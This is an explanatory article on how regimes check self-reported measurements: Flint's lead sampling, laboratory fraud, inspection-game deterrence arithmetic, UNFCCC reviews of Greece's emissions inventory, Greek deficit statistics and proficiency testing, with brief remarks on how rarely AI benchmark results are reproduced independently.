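# Checking honest reporting when everyone uses the same measurement method: review, laboratory comparison, inspection and remeasurement

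## Why a shared method does not guarantee an honest report

Many public rules depend on numbers that those bound by the rules produce themselves. Water utilities report the lead in their customers' taps, factories report what they discharge, and AI companies report how their models score on tests. To make such numbers comparable, the parties usually agree on a shared method, which is a measurement procedure that every reporting party is to follow. A reporting party is the state, company or laboratory whose result others want to check. The method specifies which instrument to use, how to prepare a sample and how to calculate the result. But a party can publish a number without having followed the method, so measurement regimes have added separate checks, from expert review of reports to fresh measurements by outsiders.

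### From the tap to the published number

Even with a shared method, someone chooses what to measure, prepares it, measures it, analyses the readings and selects which results to publish. The lead tests in Flint, Michigan, show how much these steps can change a result while the method nominally remains in force. In April 2014 the city switched its supply to the Flint River without adding chemicals to control corrosion, and lead began to leach from old pipes. Under the US Lead and Copper Rule of 1991, a utility collects water from a set of homes and must act if the 90th percentile of the samples (the level that nine in ten do not exceed) is above 15 parts per billion (ppb).

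The rule directs utilities to sample worst-case homes, those in areas with lead pipes. Flint officials claimed that every home they sampled had a lead service line, but later admitted that they did not know which homes had one, according to Langkjær-Bain's *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*. Only 13 of the 71 homes in the 2015 round came from the previous year's list of 100, according to *Lead Astray*, an investigation by the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group. Bad records alone can produce a low result at this step, and so can a quiet preference for streets with newer plumbing. The finished table would look the same in either case.

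On the state's advice, the city told residents to run the cold tap for at least five minutes before the six-hour wait that precedes sampling, which washes out water that has been standing in a lead pipe. It also handed out bottles with such small openings that residents had to fill them slowly, and slow water dislodges less lead. The rule prohibited neither practice, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not recommend against them until February 2016, in a memo from its drinking water office (Grevatt, *Clarification of Recommended Tap Sampling Procedures*, 2016). The size of the flushing effect is less certain than its direction. A Chicago study found higher lead at most sites without flushing, but the differences were not statistically significant. When New York retested school taps without flushing, nine times as many exceeded 15 ppb, based on results from a third of its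 schools.

Measurement and analysis happen inside a laboratory, where outsiders see least. The fullest catalogue of what can go wrong there is the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Promising Techniques Identified to Improve Drinking Water Laboratory Integrity* (2006). Some problems are simple errors, such as a badly calibrated instrument. Others come from incompetence. When Kentucky officials quizzed laboratory staff, several could not tell whether coliform bacteria, a standard sign of contamination, were present. Analysts can also use quality-control data selectively, keeping only the runs that passed, or report results for samples they did not analyse, which the trade calls "dry labbing". Arizona auditors found a laboratory that had never analysed 30 percent of its samples.

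Analysts can also misreport when they turn raw readings into a result. "Time travel" means changing recorded dates so that a sample which sat too long appears to have met its deadline. "Pencil whipping" means changing the data without a legitimate reason. At a US Geological Survey laboratory, an analyst falsified nitrogen and phosphorus data for about 2,300 water samples. *Faked test results reveal deeper issues at USGS lab* (E&E News) quotes the analyst's explanation that there was "very little time to run all of the samples". The analyst was under pressure to meet a deadline rather than to produce a favorable result. *Auditors warn USGS labs remain exposed to cheating* (Doyle, 2024) reports that government auditors still found "continuing deficiencies" in the agency's quality system three years after it acknowledged the case.

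The last step is deciding what to publish. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the state told Flint to drop two of its 71 samples for violating the sampling guidelines. One, at 104 ppb, came from a home with a water filter, and the other, at 20 ppb, came from a business. Each exclusion was defensible under the rule, but nobody checked the low readings for homes with filters or for businesses. Dropping the two samples lowered the 90th percentile from almost 19 ppb to 12 ppb. The 90th percentile is roughly the eighth-highest reading whether there are 71 samples or 69, so removing two high readings moved it to what had been roughly the tenth-highest.

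A team of residents and Virginia Tech scientists then collected 271 samples and found a 90th percentile lead level of 26.8 ppb. Households volunteered, so worried ones may have been over-represented. But the team had no map of the lead pipes, so it could not seek out the worst homes, which the official test was supposed to do.

### Error and deception

The Inspector General's office distinguishes inappropriate procedures from fraud, though both can produce the same wrong number. An inappropriate procedure is an unsound or unjustified departure from the method that bypasses quality control and makes results look acceptable. Fraud is the deliberate falsification of failed results so that they appear to pass. The difference is intent, which is seldom clear from the data. Five experts convened by the office listed 272 weak points in drinking water testing. They classed 64 as intentional, 31 as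 mistakes and 175 as possibly either, and left two unclassified. They ranked sample collection, which is mostly outside the laboratory's control, as the step most open to abuse.

A check designed to find incompetence can miss fraud. EPA officials told the office that laboratory certification was meant to establish technical capability and "was not designed to prevent or detect fraud". Arizona also used trained auditors to examine laboratories' electronic data. In audits of just over 140 laboratories, it found 20 cases of severe inappropriate procedures, including fraud, or about one in seven. Other states had done ordinary audits of the same laboratories and reported minimal deficiencies. These laboratories had applied to work in Arizona, so one in seven is not a national rate, but the difference between the results of the two kinds of audit is hard to dismiss.

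Falsification can also make results look worse than they are, so screening only for suspiciously good results can miss it. In 2025 a subcontractor's laboratory reported a solvent in groundwater at East Palestine, Ohio, the site of a train derailment. Other laboratories that tested portions of the same samples did not find it. EPA (2026) announced that the contamination was not there, and that the subcontractor's laboratory had altered measurements and dismissed two analysts.

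### Why the method holds and honesty does not

Agreement on a method can sustain itself. If a laboratory reports in a private unit, or follows a procedure no one else uses, customers and regulators cannot compare its results with anything. Political scientists call this a coordination problem. Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) describes such arrangements as self-enforcing, because a party that departs from them is immediately worse off, even if no one retaliates.

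Honest reporting under a shared method is an example of what Stein calls collaboration: each party does better by cheating while the others comply, so there must be some way to monitor cheating. A utility that reports a falsely low lead figure avoids public warnings, corrosion treatment and perhaps new pipes, yet still benefits from the credibility that other utilities' honest figures give the method. Laboratories may cheat to save money or to keep clients who might leave after an unwelcome result. Their margins are thin, and the Inspector General's office cites an estimate that proper quality-control tests add 10 to 20 percent to the cost of an analysis. In *CEO among those guilty of falsifying wastewater test results* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced that a laboratory's chief executive and two others had admitted falsifying data or helping to do so.

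States that expect to deal with each other again may hold back from cheating, even without inspectors, because they fear retaliation. Fearon sets out this standard argument in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, using the example of spy satellites, which each side leaves alone so that the other will do the same. But states can retaliate only if they know about the cheating, and a lead reading that someone has lowered from 19 to 12 is much easier to overlook than a destroyed satellite.

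### The inspection calculation

How much checking is enough? Suppose a false report gains the reporting party G if nobody detects it and costs F if somebody does, and let p be the probability of detection. Honesty gains nothing and costs nothing. The expected value of lying is then (1 − p)G − pF, and this falls below zero when

p > G / (G + F).

If the gain from misreporting is G = 10 and the penalty is F = 40, honest reporting is the better choice when the probability of detection, p, is above 10/50, or 0.2. Halving the penalty to 20 raises this threshold to one third. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control in terms of the chance of escaping detection.

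The p in the formula is the chance that someone checks multiplied by the chance that the check exposes the falsehood. If an inspector visits half of all sites and catches 30 percent of the false reports there, p is only 0.15, which is too low in the example. The party also acts on what it believes p to be. Avenhaus applies the model to ticket control on Munich's public transport. In theory, fines would just cover the cost of inspectors, but they brought in only about half that amount. He suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the check began.

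In AI evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, p is often low because there is no second result to compare with the first. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and found that 98.2 percent had results from only one party. In the same collection, 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. Missing details don't show that a score is false, but they make it easier to publish a false score without being caught.

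### When a difference means something

Two results may differ even when both are reported honestly. Every measurement has an uncertainty, the stated range within which the laboratory expects the true value to lie at a given confidence. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, calls two results compatible when they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. For independent measurements, that uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two standard uncertainties.

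Suppose a factory reports 96 units with a standard uncertainty of 3, and an inspector measures 103 with a standard uncertainty of 4. The combined standard uncertainty is √(9 + 16) = 5, so with the common multiple of 2, the results would be incompatible only if they differed by more than 10. Two honest laboratories would differ by 7 or more about one time in six, so this gap does not prove dishonesty. If the inspector had measured 111, the results would be incompatible, but there could still be an innocent explanation. According to the JCGM, one side may have understated its uncertainty, or the quantity may have changed between the two measurements.

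A laboratory that shifts every report by 5 units in the same direction can pass each comparison, because the uncertainty of a single comparison is also 5 units. Repeated comparisons can reveal the shift. Over 25 independent comparisons, the uncertainty of the average gap falls from 5 units to 1, which makes a constant gap of 5 units easy to detect.

Accusing people over smaller gaps means accusing more honest people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are false, and a threshold catches half of them but wrongly flags one honest report in twenty. It produces 10 true alarms and 49 false ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more false reports. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), illustrates this trade-off with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. To be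 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, police should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more, so they let off most drivers travelling at 104 km/h.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest party is falsely accused with probability a and loses C when that happens, the condition becomes p > (G + aC)/(G + F). With a = 0.1 and C = 20, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to 0.24. False alarms hurt inspectors too. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who is free to skip the check is therefore tempted to skip it whenever the other side seems honest, and some cheating returns. In his model, the inspector can prevent this by committing publicly and credibly to check every time at a stated sensitivity.

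### Five checks and how to judge them

Measurement regimes rely on five main checks, which differ in what they compare with what.

- Expert review compares a report with its own supporting documents and with the rules of the shared method.
- A proficiency test compares a laboratory's result on a supplied sample with an assigned value, the value that the organisers treat as correct; Syke, the Finnish Environment Institute, in *Proficiency tests and interlaboratory comparisons*, defines it as a comparison between laboratories with grading criteria fixed in advance.
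- A key comparison sets national measurement institutes' results for the same or matching items against one another.
- On-site inspection compares the report with the records, equipment and material at the place where the activity happens.
- Independent remeasurement compares the reported number with a new measurement of the same thing by someone the reporting party does not control, which is how researchers exposed Volkswagen's diesel cars.

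Six questions bring out how much any of these is worth in practice.

- Who picks the object? In Flint, the city under test picked the homes.
- Does the reporting party have notice? Even a short warning can be enough to repair a file. At one laboratory, an analyst was under orders to fill in past calibration dates while Arizona's auditors were in the building.
- Does anyone measure again? A file can be complete and consistent and still describe a sample that nobody analysed.
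- Who pays? An auditor whom the reporting party chooses and pays has a reason to find little.
- What follows a bad result? This is the F of the inspection calculation. If the only consequence is a request for a corrected form, worth 1 against a gain of 10, detection has to be over 90 percent likely before honesty pays.
- What does it cost? Arizona's data-analysis software cost $15,000, on top of the trained auditors to use it. The Virginia Tech team spent close to $300,000 on Flint alone.

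## Reviewing reports on paper with expert teams

Expert review requires the least work from outsiders, because they measure nothing themselves. A large and well-documented example is the review of national greenhouse gas inventories under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). An inventory is a country's account of its emissions, by gas and by source. Statisticians mostly calculate the figures by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as the energy in the coal that power stations burned, by an emission factor, the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. Few of the figures come from instruments on chimneys. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes the shared method and supplies default factors for countries that lack their own.

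### From submission to final report

Developed countries submit an inventory each April, made up of standard tables and a report explaining the methods and data sources. Annual reviews of every inventory became mandatory in 2003. *Current review processes under the Convention* (2012), a paper by the UNFCCC secretariat, describes three stages of review.

1. In the initial check, secretariat staff confirm that the submission is complete and in the right format.
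2. In the synthesis and assessment, staff compare the country's data and emission factors with those of other countries, with earlier years and with international statistics. They publish the comparison, but not their list of suspected problems in each inventory.
3. In the individual review, a team of experts takes up those problems and looks for others. A generalist covers matters that cut across the inventory, and specialists cover energy, industrial processes, agriculture, land use and forestry, and waste.

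Governments nominate the experts, who must pass an examination before they can review inventories. The secretariat chooses each team and appoints two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. So the country under review does not pick its reviewers, but it knows who they are and when they will work.

The team then sends questions to the country. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets for developed countries, put deadlines on this exchange. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006) lists them. The team had 25 weeks from the inventory's due date to list the problems. The country then had six weeks to answer or send revised estimates, the team had eight weeks to write a draft report, and the country had four weeks to comment on it. A final report could therefore take ten months or more.

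Many of the questions reviewers raise have innocent answers. Oinonen (2008), in *Introduction to the Initial Review Report of Greece*, gives an example from the 2007 review that he helped to lead. Greek production of clinker, the intermediate product in cement making, seemed to shift to a new level between 1994 and 1995. The Greek inventory team explained the shift, and the reviewers confirmed the explanation from data for individual plants.

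### Desk, centralised and in-country reviews

The reviewers saw those plant data because they were in Athens. In a desk review, experts work from home. The secretariat had stopped using this format for inventories by 2012 because it found that scattered teams were hard to coordinate and wrote poor reports.

In a centralised review, the experts meet in Bonn for a week and cover three to five countries, usually with at least two specialists per sector. They can ask officials questions but see only what the officials send. In an in-country review, about six experts spend a week in one country, and the rules called for such a visit at least once every five years. The team in Athens could search the archives and the inventory team's electronic files, and it also visited the office that ran the national registry of emission allowances. But the visit was announced in advance, the host decided who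 was available to meet the team, and nobody measured any emissions.

### Replacing a faulty estimate

Under the Kyoto Protocol, review teams could also substitute their own figure, called an "adjustment", if a country's emission estimate was missing or broke the IPCC guidelines and the country did not fix it when asked. Each country received an emission allowance for 2008 to 2012 based on its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, so it could gain by overstating its base-year emissions or understating its emissions in 2008 to 2012.

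The team first made its own estimate. The preferred way was to use the simplest IPCC method with default factors. If that was impossible, the team could extrapolate from other years or borrow an average from similar countries. It then multiplied the result by a conservativeness factor:

adjusted estimate = M × CF

Here M is the team's estimate (or the one component it replaced), and CF is the factor, which depended on how uncertain that kind of estimate usually is.

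| Usual uncertainty | Factor for base-year emissions | Factor for 2008–2012 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10–30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 30–50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 50–100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the plausible range, so the adjusted figure was probably worse for the country than the true figure. Suppose a country left out a very uncertain source in 2010 and the reviewers put it at 1 million tonnes. The adjustment would add 1.37 million tonnes to the country's emissions total.

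The Greek review of 2007 shows how this worked with real numbers, which UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007) sets out in full. Greek power stations burned lignite, a soft brown coal, containing 288,585 terajoules (TJ) of energy in 1990. Greece cited a study by its power company that gave an emission factor of 122 tonnes of carbon dioxide per TJ, but its inventory used 122.173. The reviewers traced the difference to rounding: someone had converted the factor to carbon, rounded it and converted it back. Greece defended its figure, so the team recalculated:

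288,585 × 122 = 35.207 million tonnes

35.207 × 0.98 = 34.503 million tonnes

Greece had reported 35.257 million tonnes. The rounding accounted for only 50,000 tonnes of the reduction, and the conservativeness factor for the other 704,000. The official reason for the adjustment was a lack of transparency. The reviewers had to show only that Greece had not justified its figure, which is much easier to do from a file than proving the figure false.

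The largest adjustment concerned nitrous oxide from burning fuel. For solid fuels in power stations, Greece had used a factor of 15.94 kilograms per TJ, compared with an IPCC default of 1.4. Greece replied that it had no systematic measurements and had taken a value from a European handbook. It had reported 4,600 tonnes of nitrous oxide. The default factor gives 404 tonnes, which the conservativeness factor of 0.73 reduces to 295.

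Nothing in the review shows that Greece inflated either figure on purpose, but the two cases can still be used to test the deterrent. In the inspection calculation, honest reporting is the better choice if p > G / (G + F), where p is the chance of detection, G the gain from overstating and F the penalty. If the reviewers' figures before the conservativeness factor were correct, the gain for lignite is 50 and the penalty 704, so a 7 percent chance of detection is enough. For nitrous oxide, the gain is 4,196 and the penalty 109, so the chance of detection has to be about 97 percent. The penalty grows with the corrected estimate rather than the size of the overstatement, so on its own it deters small exaggerations far better than large ones.

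Reviewers found some problems because two sets of figures were inconsistent. Greece reported that domestic flights used 20,602 TJ of fuel for 118,550 take-offs and landings in 1990, and 17,394 TJ for 203,110 in 2004. The reviewers tried several assumptions about fuel use, one of which implied that domestic flights averaged more than 1,000 kilometres, about the distance from Athens to Rome. They also scaled the 2004 fuel figure in proportion to the number of take-offs and landings and got 10,152 TJ for 1990, less than half of what Greece had reported.

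The team made six adjustments, which together cut the estimate of Greece's base-year emissions by 3.7 percent, from 111.1 to 107.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Under the EU's internal division of its target, Greece could emit 125 percent of its base-year level in each of five years, so every tonne in the base year added 6.25 tonnes to its allowance. The allowance fell from 694.1 to 668.7 million tonnes.

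All six adjustments corrected overestimates because the rules did not let reviewers apply an adjustment that would raise a country's base-year figure. Any underestimates therefore went uncorrected, so the six adjustments do not show that countries tended to exaggerate.

### Greece before the Compliance Committee

Greece missed the deadline for accepting or rejecting the adjustments, and under the rules its silence counted as acceptance. The case that followed was about whether Greece could keep producing inventories at all.

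The National Observatory of Athens had been compiling Greece's inventory under a contract that ended in 2007, and the environment ministry was taking over. During the April 2007 visit, the reviewers asked to meet the staff who would do the work, but no meeting took place. The team listed this as a "question of implementation", the formal step that sent a problem to the protocol's Compliance Committee. Greece meanwhile submitted its next inventory seven months late.

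The committee's enforcement branch held a hearing in March 2008, at which Greece described a new system and new staff. The branch acknowledged the progress but wanted to know how the system would keep working after the next change of contractor. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) declared Greece in non-compliance on 17 April, by eight votes to one, and suspended it from the protocol's carbon trading mechanisms. Greece submitted an inventory on time that week, but this did not change the outcome. The ruling was the first of its kind since the protocol took effect in 2005, according to Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading*.

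A new team visited Greece, met the staff and found the system working. Greece regained its trading rights on 13 November, as the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records. The suspension had lasted almost seven months and seems to have produced a better inventory office. By October 2012 the enforcement branch had considered questions about eight countries. It sanctioned Greece for weak administration, however, and did not find that anyone had reported a false number.

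### The cost and effect of the reviews

Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, tried to establish what this work achieved. He had been a lead reviewer. Shortly before a meeting of lead reviewers in 2016, he sent a questionnaire asking about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff to estimate how much effort they had put in. Only 46 replied, a little over 20 percent, and about 70 percent of them came from developed countries.

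Their answers add up to about 150 working days for an in-country review and 83 per country for a centralised one, including preparation, the review week and writing the report. Secretariat staff spend about twice as long finalising a report as preparing for the review, because they check that teams treat all countries alike. About a fifth of the 40 to 44 reviews each year took place in the country concerned. For 42 reviews, eight of them in-country, the total is 8 × 150 + 34 × 83 = 4,022 days. Pulles puts the annual figure at about 4,000, a quarter of it worked by secretariat staff. That is roughly the work of 18 full-time employees, which is modest for a treaty, but it does not include the time countries spent answering questions.

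Countries restate earlier years in each inventory, so Pulles estimated the effect by comparing the five successive figures they gave for 2008 emissions in their 2010 to 2014 submissions. He left out land use and forestry at first. Most revisions were between 0.03 and 3 percent, and increases were about as common as decreases. The uncertainty of national totals is generally 3 to 8 percent, so the revisions looked like random variation around the same value. Pulles, who compares the process to "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut", could not show that later estimates were closer to the truth.

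Review did least to settle the numbers for land use and forestry, where the shared method was loosest. Several countries, including Germany and Australia, reported in some submissions that this sector had released carbon in 2008 and in others that it had absorbed carbon. Review teams accepted these reversals year after year. Pulles blames the IPCC guidance more than the reviewers, but the result is awkward for the review too.

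His figures are a good reason to doubt that annual review made national totals much more accurate between 2010 and 2014, but they are weaker evidence about earlier years. The Greek adjustments date from 2007, when reviewers were examining the base-year figures that fixed each country's allowance, and those reviews may have mattered most.

Comparing corrections with uncertainty can also make important ones look insignificant. Greece's 3.7 percent cut would count as insignificant because it falls within the usual 3 to 8 percent uncertainty range. Yet it removed 25.4 million tonnes of allowance that Greece could have used or sold. A small error that always favours the reporting party is worth correcting, even if reviewers cannot show that any single estimate is wrong. Pulles recognises that uncertainty has financial consequences once allowances have a price, but says that technical analysis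 cannot solve that problem.

He also concedes that review may have brought "deterrence of cheating", greater confidence, and more complete and transparent reports. Insiders broadly agree about completeness. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) report in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* that review directly led to material improvements. Pulles is one of the co-authors, and all of them had worked in or around the system, so their view is informed but hardly detached.

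Deterrence is harder to judge, because small revisions could occur in at least three situations. Countries may be ones that would have reported honestly without review, in which case review deterred nothing. They may have been tempted to misreport but held back because reviewers would read their figures, in which case review worked very well. Or they may have misreported and the reviewers did not notice. Telling these situations apart would require a group of similar countries without review, or an independent figure such as an estimate from atmospheric measurements.

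Pulles proposes letting reviewers ignore any problem that changes the total by less than a half or a third of its uncertainty, provided that the country names its data sources, passes the automated checks and uses emission factors within the IPCC's default range. This would have avoided the argument over Greek lignite, and the last condition would probably still have caught the nitrous oxide factor. But a country could also use a published threshold to work out how much it can misreport without being questioned. With an uncertainty of 6 percent, that would be 2 or 3 percent of national emissions. If reviewers checked a few small items at random, they would still save some effort, and countries couldn't be sure that small misstatements would go unquestioned.

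### Review under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement extended this kind of review from about 40 countries to nearly all countries. Each country is to submit a biennial transparency report with an emissions inventory and an account of progress towards its own climate target. The first reports were due by the end of 2024.

Reviewers were scarce even before that. The UN pays them no fee, and they do the reviews alongside their ordinary jobs. The number taking part in inventory reviews fell from 165 in 2010 to 126 in 2011. Hanle and colleagues calculated that if every country reported on time, the new system would need about three times as many experts as in 2017 and 2018, and 98 secretariat review officers, compared with about 25 at the time. Hanle and colleagues proposed paying reviewers, which would cost about $4 million a year.

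Countries had submitted 129 reports by February 2026, 87 of them from developing countries, according to *Transparency Outlook*, a presentation by a secretariat manager (Jigme, 2026). EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports 50 completed reviews across 2024 and 2025, involving over 300 experts. That left 79 reports to review. The secretariat planned 32 more reviews for the first quarter of 2026, which would reduce the backlog to 47 if all went ahead. The second round of reports is due at the end of December 2026.

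The secretariat completed 47 reviews in 2025. At that rate, reviewing 129 reports would take more than two and a half years, but a new set arrives every two years. The pace planned for early 2026 was much faster, so the backlog may be limited to the first round.

Finding experts who can spare the time, and staff to support them, is probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of qualified people. The secretariat had certified 1,700 review experts by June 2025, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025). EnviroNews Nigeria reports that 225 experts carried out 25 in-country and four centralised reviews in the first half of 2025. At the rates in Pulles's survey, those reviews would have taken about 4,100 working days, as many as the old system used in a year, and the new reports cover more than emissions.

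The reports are also harder to compare because countries set their targets in different forms. UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* describes a May 2026 meeting at which 87 experts agreed on guidance for eight recurring problems.

The consequences of a bad review have changed more. Paris reviewers can recommend improvements, but they cannot adjust an estimate, and no committee branch can suspend a country from trading because of their findings. The agreement describes the framework as facilitative and non-punitive. Countries accepted review on those terms, and many of them are reporting in this detail for the first time, so help may be more useful to them than penalties. But the formal penalty, F in the inspection calculation, is now close to zero. The only remaining penalty is embarrassment, which depends on somebody reading the review report.

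### The Greek deficit

Greece is also the best-known case where reviewers checking reports on paper raised the right doubts but failed to stop the misreporting. EU countries report their government deficit and debt to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, under common accounting rules. The figures matter because EU rules limit deficits to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). When Eurostat doubts a figure, it can publish it with a reservation, a public note that the figure may be unreliable.

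In 2004 Greece had to revise its deficit for 2003 from 1.7 to 4.6 percent of GDP. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) counts ten Eurostat visits and five reservations about Greek data from 2004 onwards. These checks did not prevent further large revisions. In October 2009, after a change of government, Greece raised its reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0 to 7.7 percent of GDP and its forecast for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 percent. Further work raised the 2009 figure to 13.6 percent in April 2010 and 15.4 percent that November. It also raised the 2008 figure to 9.4 percent.

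The Commission's report found poor statistical work and, more seriously, a statistical office without secure independence from the finance ministry. The shared method was not the problem, since every other member state used the same accounting rules and revisions on this scale were extremely rare elsewhere. Some of the missing spending was unpaid hospital bills, which an outsider cannot see in a summary table if nobody has entered them.

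Eurostat's visits did not fill this gap, because Eurostat had only limited rights to examine the accounts behind the figures. The Commission had asked for stronger powers in 2005, but member governments refused and only agreed in July 2010. Under Regulation 679/2010, when Eurostat identifies significant risks in a country's data, it can inspect the accounts of central, regional and local government and of social security funds, including the detailed records behind them. A further regulation in 2011 allowed fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for misrepresenting the figures deliberately or through serious negligence.

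The climate reviewers of 2007 and Eurostat both had a Greek file that did not add up. The climate reviewers could replace the doubtful number with one that was worse for Greece, so Greece bore the consequences of the doubt. A Eurostat reservation left the number in place, and for five years the consequences fell mainly on those who relied on it.

### What reviewers can find in a file

A review team is good at finding omissions, arithmetic errors and unexplained departures from the method. It can also find figures out of line with other years or countries. Greece's ratio of lubricants to road fuel, for example, was nine times the average of three other countries. The reviewers calculated that the country's many two-stroke mopeds, which burn oil mixed with petrol, could not explain the difference.

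A file that is false but consistent is much harder to catch. Pulles notes that the review checks inventories against the agreed requirements, not against independent measurements. The international statistics used as a cross-check are not fully independent, because under the Kyoto rules they came from sources whose data the countries themselves had originally produced. If a ministry understates coal use in its national energy statistics, the same low figure is likely to appear in the international database. Under the rules, reviewers were also not supposed to spend time searching for national data that the country had not supplied. If a default emission factor is wrong, every country that uses it will make the same error, so comparing their inventories will not reveal it.

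Review still makes lying more work. To hide coal use, a government would have to keep its energy statistics, trade figures and power company records consistent with each other for many years and through changes of staff. Review protects best when separate offices keep overlapping records and have no shared interest in the result. In Greece, the ministry that wanted a low deficit had influence over the office that reported it. When outsiders review an AI company's risk reports, the company may hold nearly all the records.

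## Testing laboratories with samples whose answer is known

A proficiency test can expose errors even when a laboratory's records are consistent, because the organiser sends every laboratory a sample of the same material and compares each result with the assigned value. The comparison covers only the laboratory's part of the work, so Flint's laboratory could have passed a lead test every year while the city went on choosing the wrong homes to sample.

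### Preparing, sending and grading the samples

Suppose an organiser wants to test laboratories that measure lead in drinking water. It makes up one large batch, mixes it thoroughly and divides it into bottles. If the bottles differ, a laboratory may get a bad grade because of its bottle, so the organiser first analyses a few of them. A common rule is that the standard deviation between bottles should stay below 0.3 times σ, the standard deviation used for grading. At that limit, uneven bottles widen the spread of results from competent laboratories by only about 4 percent. The organiser also has to check that the lead stays dissolved during shipping and storage.

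The bottles go out together, with instructions and a deadline. Eurofins, a testing company that also runs proficiency tests, tells participants to use the same procedures as for all their other samples. The organiser keeps the assigned value secret until the deadline has passed, and then grades the results. For a numerical result, the usual grade is the z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result. If the laboratory reports 57 ppb, the assigned value is 50 ppb and σ is 2.5 ppb, then z = (57 − 50)/2.5 = 2.8. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning that the laboratory should look for a cause, and a score of 3 or more calls for corrective action. A score of 2.8 is therefore a warning. iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* reproduces ISO 13528, the international standard for scoring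 these tests.

The grade depends heavily on σ. With σ = 2, the same 57 ppb would score 3.5 and require corrective action. If the organiser instead calculated σ from the participants' own results, and these were scattered enough to give σ = 4, the score would be 1.75 and require no action. ISO 13528 therefore favours a σ based on how accurate the results need to be for their intended use.

Competent laboratories sometimes get warnings by chance. If their results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about 5 percent of scores will fall beyond ±2 and about 0.3 percent beyond ±3. A competent laboratory that reports 20 substances in one round has about a 60 percent chance of at least one warning.

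The consequences of a bad grade are often mild. ILAC (2024), the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, requires its members to check that a laboratory with unsatisfactory results has promptly corrected the problem. Each member decides what to do about laboratories that persistently perform poorly.

### Where the assigned value comes from

The most direct way to know a sample's answer is to prepare the sample, for example by dissolving a weighed amount of lead in lead-free water. The assigned value then does not depend on results from the laboratories under test. But the organiser can make a mistake, or the substance can change after preparation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2000) described a round in which one of the chemicals added to the samples was no longer there. None of the 20 laboratories that qualified for scoring found every chemical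 on the organisers' list with the required data. Two received the top grade for detecting the missing chemical's breakdown product.

Errors can also arise after the sample leaves the organiser. In a test of water laboratories, Eurofins (2022) gave some participants the wrong instructions for diluting a concentrate. It sent a correction and planned to exclude results based on the original instructions as outliers, so that they would not affect the assigned value.

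Sludge from a treatment plant is a more realistic sample than purified water with added lead, but nobody knows exactly what is in it. The organiser can have a reference laboratory measure it with a better method, but any error by that laboratory then affects everyone's grade. If the true value is 50 and the reference laboratory gets 47, a laboratory that reports 53 scores 2.4 instead of 1.2.

The organiser can allow for this by adding the uncertainty of the assigned value, u, to the formula:

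z′ = (x − assigned value) / √(σ² + u²)

With u = 1.5, the result of 57 in the earlier example scores 2.4 instead of 2.8. The correction makes the grading more lenient but does not remove the reference laboratory's error.

The third option is to use the consensus of the participants, often a median or another average that a few extreme results barely affect. This costs little and works for almost any material, but it fails if most laboratories make the same mistake. Suppose the true value is 50 and a flaw in a popular instrument raises the consensus to 56. A laboratory that reports 57 now scores 0.4, while one that correctly reports 50 scores −2.4 and gets a warning. AI evaluators who all rely on the same testing software could share an error too. ISO 13528 allows both consensus values and values set independently of the participants, but notes advantages to the independent ones.

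### The chemical weapons laboratories

The OPCW oversees the international ban on chemical weapons. Its tests are harder than measuring lead in water, because a laboratory has to identify which of an almost unlimited number of chemicals are present. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation uses designated laboratories to analyse samples from chemical plants and from investigations of alleged attacks. It does not reveal which laboratories worked on which case. Several of these laboratories belong to the armed forces of countries that have accused one another of breaking the ban, so a government may have to accept a result from a laboratory whose owner it distrusts.

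*OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a round from late 2000. Participants received water, soil and an extract from a wipe, each with a blank, a similar material without the added chemicals. The soil was heavily contaminated with fuel oil, and the water contained polyethylene glycols, which can hide the signals analysts look for. The samples in a round usually contain four to nine added chemicals in total, at concentrations of at least 1 to 10 parts per million. The OPCW's own laboratory analysed the samples in parallel to prepare for judging the results. Its senior chemist, who had attended the preparation of the samples, did not take part in the analysis.

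Their account also shows how a careful laboratory can report a chemical that isn't in the sample. Some of the acids left behind by nerve agents do not evaporate, so chemists must convert them into other compounds before a gas chromatograph can separate them. Acid left in the instrument from one run can react with chemicals injected in the next, and the product can look like a new finding. To guard against such errors, the OPCW team synthesised every chemical it had detected and checked that the synthetic version behaved the same way.

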